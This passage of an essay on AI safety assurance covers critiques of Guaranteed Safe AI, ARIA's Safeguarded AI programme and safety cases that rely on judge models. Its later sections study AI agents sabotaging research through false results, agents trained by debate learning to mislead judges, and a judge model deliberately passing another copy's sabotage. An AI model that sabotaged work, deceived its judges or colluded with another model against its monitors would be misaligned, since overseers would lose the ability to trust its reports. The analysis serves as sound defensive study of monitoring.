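Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used program for testing Python code, criticised the proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds argued that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for existing verifiers, and that treating its floating-point numbers as real numbers makes the conclusions irrelevant. Putting a verifier around the model only moves the problem, because someone must then show that the world model is accurate and the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer people to spend that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

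The DNA example drew particular criticism. Nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so Hatfield-Dodds thought that proving a sequence harmless to people would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

Andrew Dickson made a similar case in an essay. Engineers used formal methods to verify the software on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed or that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. Dickson expects guarantees about AI to be limited in the same way, covering at best a rough approximation of the world for a short time. A useful world model would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions, such as the state of a patient's body. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would not know whether the machine in the laboratory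 was the one described in the proof.

Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that the guarantees are about a model, but argues that a model can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, not its exact value. If the temperature does stay below 50 degrees, a proof that relies on that limit is valid. Ammann calls such a model a sound overapproximation, because it allows for everything that could happen and perhaps for other things too. It also doesn't need complete data about the starting conditions.

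A model that allows for too many possible effects is useless. If the DNA model had to allow for every effect that biologists can't exclude, the verifier would reject almost every order, including harmless ones. It would be sound only in the trivial way that a checker that rejects everything is sound. Ammann's temperature example works because engineers already know what limits a temperature, but nobody has shown that similar limits exist for unfamiliar proteins.

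Her other replies are stronger. Dickson described the proponents as promising failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe answered that the 2024 proposal doesn't rely on this, since a specification can allow a small probability of harm. Ammann adds that guarantees covering a short period can be valuable. In one design, a capable AI controls a machine while a simpler controller stands by. The verifier only has to prove that the simpler controller could still recover for the next couple of steps, not that the AI will always be safe. This could work for a car or a power station, but it would not help once a machine had released a dangerous virus, because no controller can bring the virus back.

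One critic wrote in a comment under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. This overlooks the monitor's purpose. In Ord's terms, the proof deals with P(X|A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is sound, while the monitor is meant to reduce P(X|¬A), the probability of disaster if it isn't. But the criticism of the name is fair, since "guaranteed" suggests that the second probability is zero.

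Ammann also points out that every approach to AI safety makes assumptions about the world, and that in this one they are at least written down for others to examine. That is an advantage over relying on a developer's impression that an AI model seems safe, but it doesn't make the assumptions more likely to be true. The critics seem right that nobody can yet write a model of biology or human behaviour that is both sound and useful. The proponents have the better case for software and computer chips, because much of the "world" there is itself a formal object.

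### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The largest test of the idea has moved towards those easier fields. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, put £59 million into a programme described on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Dalrymple led the programme at first. According to ARIA, it originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. One part would develop a common language for models and specifications, with software to check proof certificates. Another would use frontier AI to help experts build the world models and to train systems that a verifier could check. The last part would apply the results.

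In late 2025, the programme stopped selecting a team for the second of these parts. According to an interview that ARIA (2025) published in November, this was because many of the necessary AI capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. The programme instead widened its work on the language and the checking software.

That prediction has held up well for writing proofs. The 2024 proposal treated the skilled labour needed to produce proofs as a major obstacle, and in November 2026 Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines of AI-written Lean. No comparable result has removed the doubts about world models.

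Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes in the second version of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, how its thinking has changed since 2024. ARIA says it is shifting towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics, and wants to turn its tools into open infrastructure. It also accepts proposals on a rolling basis and expects to fund a small number of them. Verified software and chips would be useful even if nobody built a gatekeeper for the wider world.

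### Where a judge enters an AI safety case

Most AI developers can't prove that their systems are safe, so some researchers have borrowed the safety case from nuclear power and aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. It starts with a claim such as "this system will not cause a catastrophe" and divides it into smaller claims until each is supported by something people can inspect, such as test results.

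In 2024, Joshua Clymer and three colleagues described four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer could argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, that it would behave well even if it could do harm, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Any of these arguments can depend on an automated judge. A developer who claims that a model can't help to build a weapon may have used another model to grade its answers. Safeguards often include a model that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. In the fourth argument, the judge's verdict is the main evidence. That argument would be as empty as Roxanne's list if the only evidence for trusting the advisers came from the advisers themselves.

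The evidence a developer needs depends on what the judge does. For a grader of ordinary test answers, agreement with human experts on a sample may be enough. For a monitor meant to catch a hostile agent, developers can have a red team try to get harmful actions past it. This is better evidence because the red team looks for the monitor's weak points instead of sampling at random. It still depends on the red team being at least as good as the agent at finding those weak points.

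A sketch of a safety case that Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and two colleagues published in 2025 depends on a judge in a less obvious way. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides who wins. The hope is that a false claim will be easier for an opponent to expose than for its author to defend. The case then rests on four claims:

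1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim depends on the judge because the judge's decisions determine who is good at the game. The second depends on the judge even more. If some kinds of false argument reliably win, training will teach the agent to use them, and its high score will be evidence of skill at misleading the judge. A low average error rate doesn't rule this out, as the training experiments with faulty checkers showed. The fourth claim partly protects against occasional mistakes, but not against an agent that makes a mistake on purpose at the worst moment.

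Buhl and her colleagues present the sketch as a list of problems to solve, not a finished case. They also want guarantees that training explores enough possible behaviour, because an agent that never tries debating honestly could avoid learning to do it.

### Making the premise explicit

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who co-wrote the work on possibly perfect components, have developed a method for safety cases called Assurance 2.0. A safety case's authors must state why each step from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim is justified. Reviewers can then attach "defeaters", specific reasons why the step might fail. The authors must answer each defeater, change the argument, or record the defeater as a remaining doubt and explain why it is acceptable. The evidence must also be unlikely to have occurred if the claim were false, a requirement that Roxanne's readings failed.

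Suppose a company writes, "A judge model read 30,000 of the agent's outputs, chosen at random, and found no sabotage. Therefore the agent sabotages fewer than one output in 10,000." The arithmetic looks right, since the 95% confidence limit for a sample of n outputs with no failures is 3/n, which here is one in 10,000. But this limit applies only to sabotage that the judge detects, and the company has assumed, without saying so, that the judge detects all of it.

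Let s be the share of outputs that the agent sabotages and f the share of sabotaged outputs that the judge accepts. What the company has shown is that s(1 − f) is below one in 10,000, so

s < 0.0001 / (1 − f).

If f is 10%, the limit on s is one in 9,000, which is almost as good as the company claimed. The limit rises to one in 1,000 if f is 90% and to one in 100 if f is 99%. If the judge accepts all sabotage, the 30,000 clean verdicts are no evidence about the agent.

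The company has to support the claim in its safety case that f, the fraction of sabotaged outputs the judge misses, is at most 10%. It could test the judge by hiding sabotaged outputs among ordinary ones. If the judge catches all of 30 randomly chosen examples, f is below about 10% with 95% confidence, but only for sabotage like the examples. A reviewer could object that employees wrote the examples and that the agent's own sabotage might be subtler. The company could answer by training a copy of the agent to get sabotage past the judge, then measuring how often it succeeds. If the company also used this judge to train the agent, the agent might already have learned what the judge misses, so a reviewer could ask that experts or a judge that played no part in the training check a sample.

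Other objections are harder to test. The agent and the judge might be versions of the same model, and the judge might let sabotage through deliberately. The agent might also recognise the planted examples as a test. If the company can't answer such an objection, a reviewer can set f to 1 and see what remains of the case. The case may still hold if the agent has no access to critical systems and people independently repeat its important experiments, but it won't hold if the case's only other support is a second judge built from the same model.
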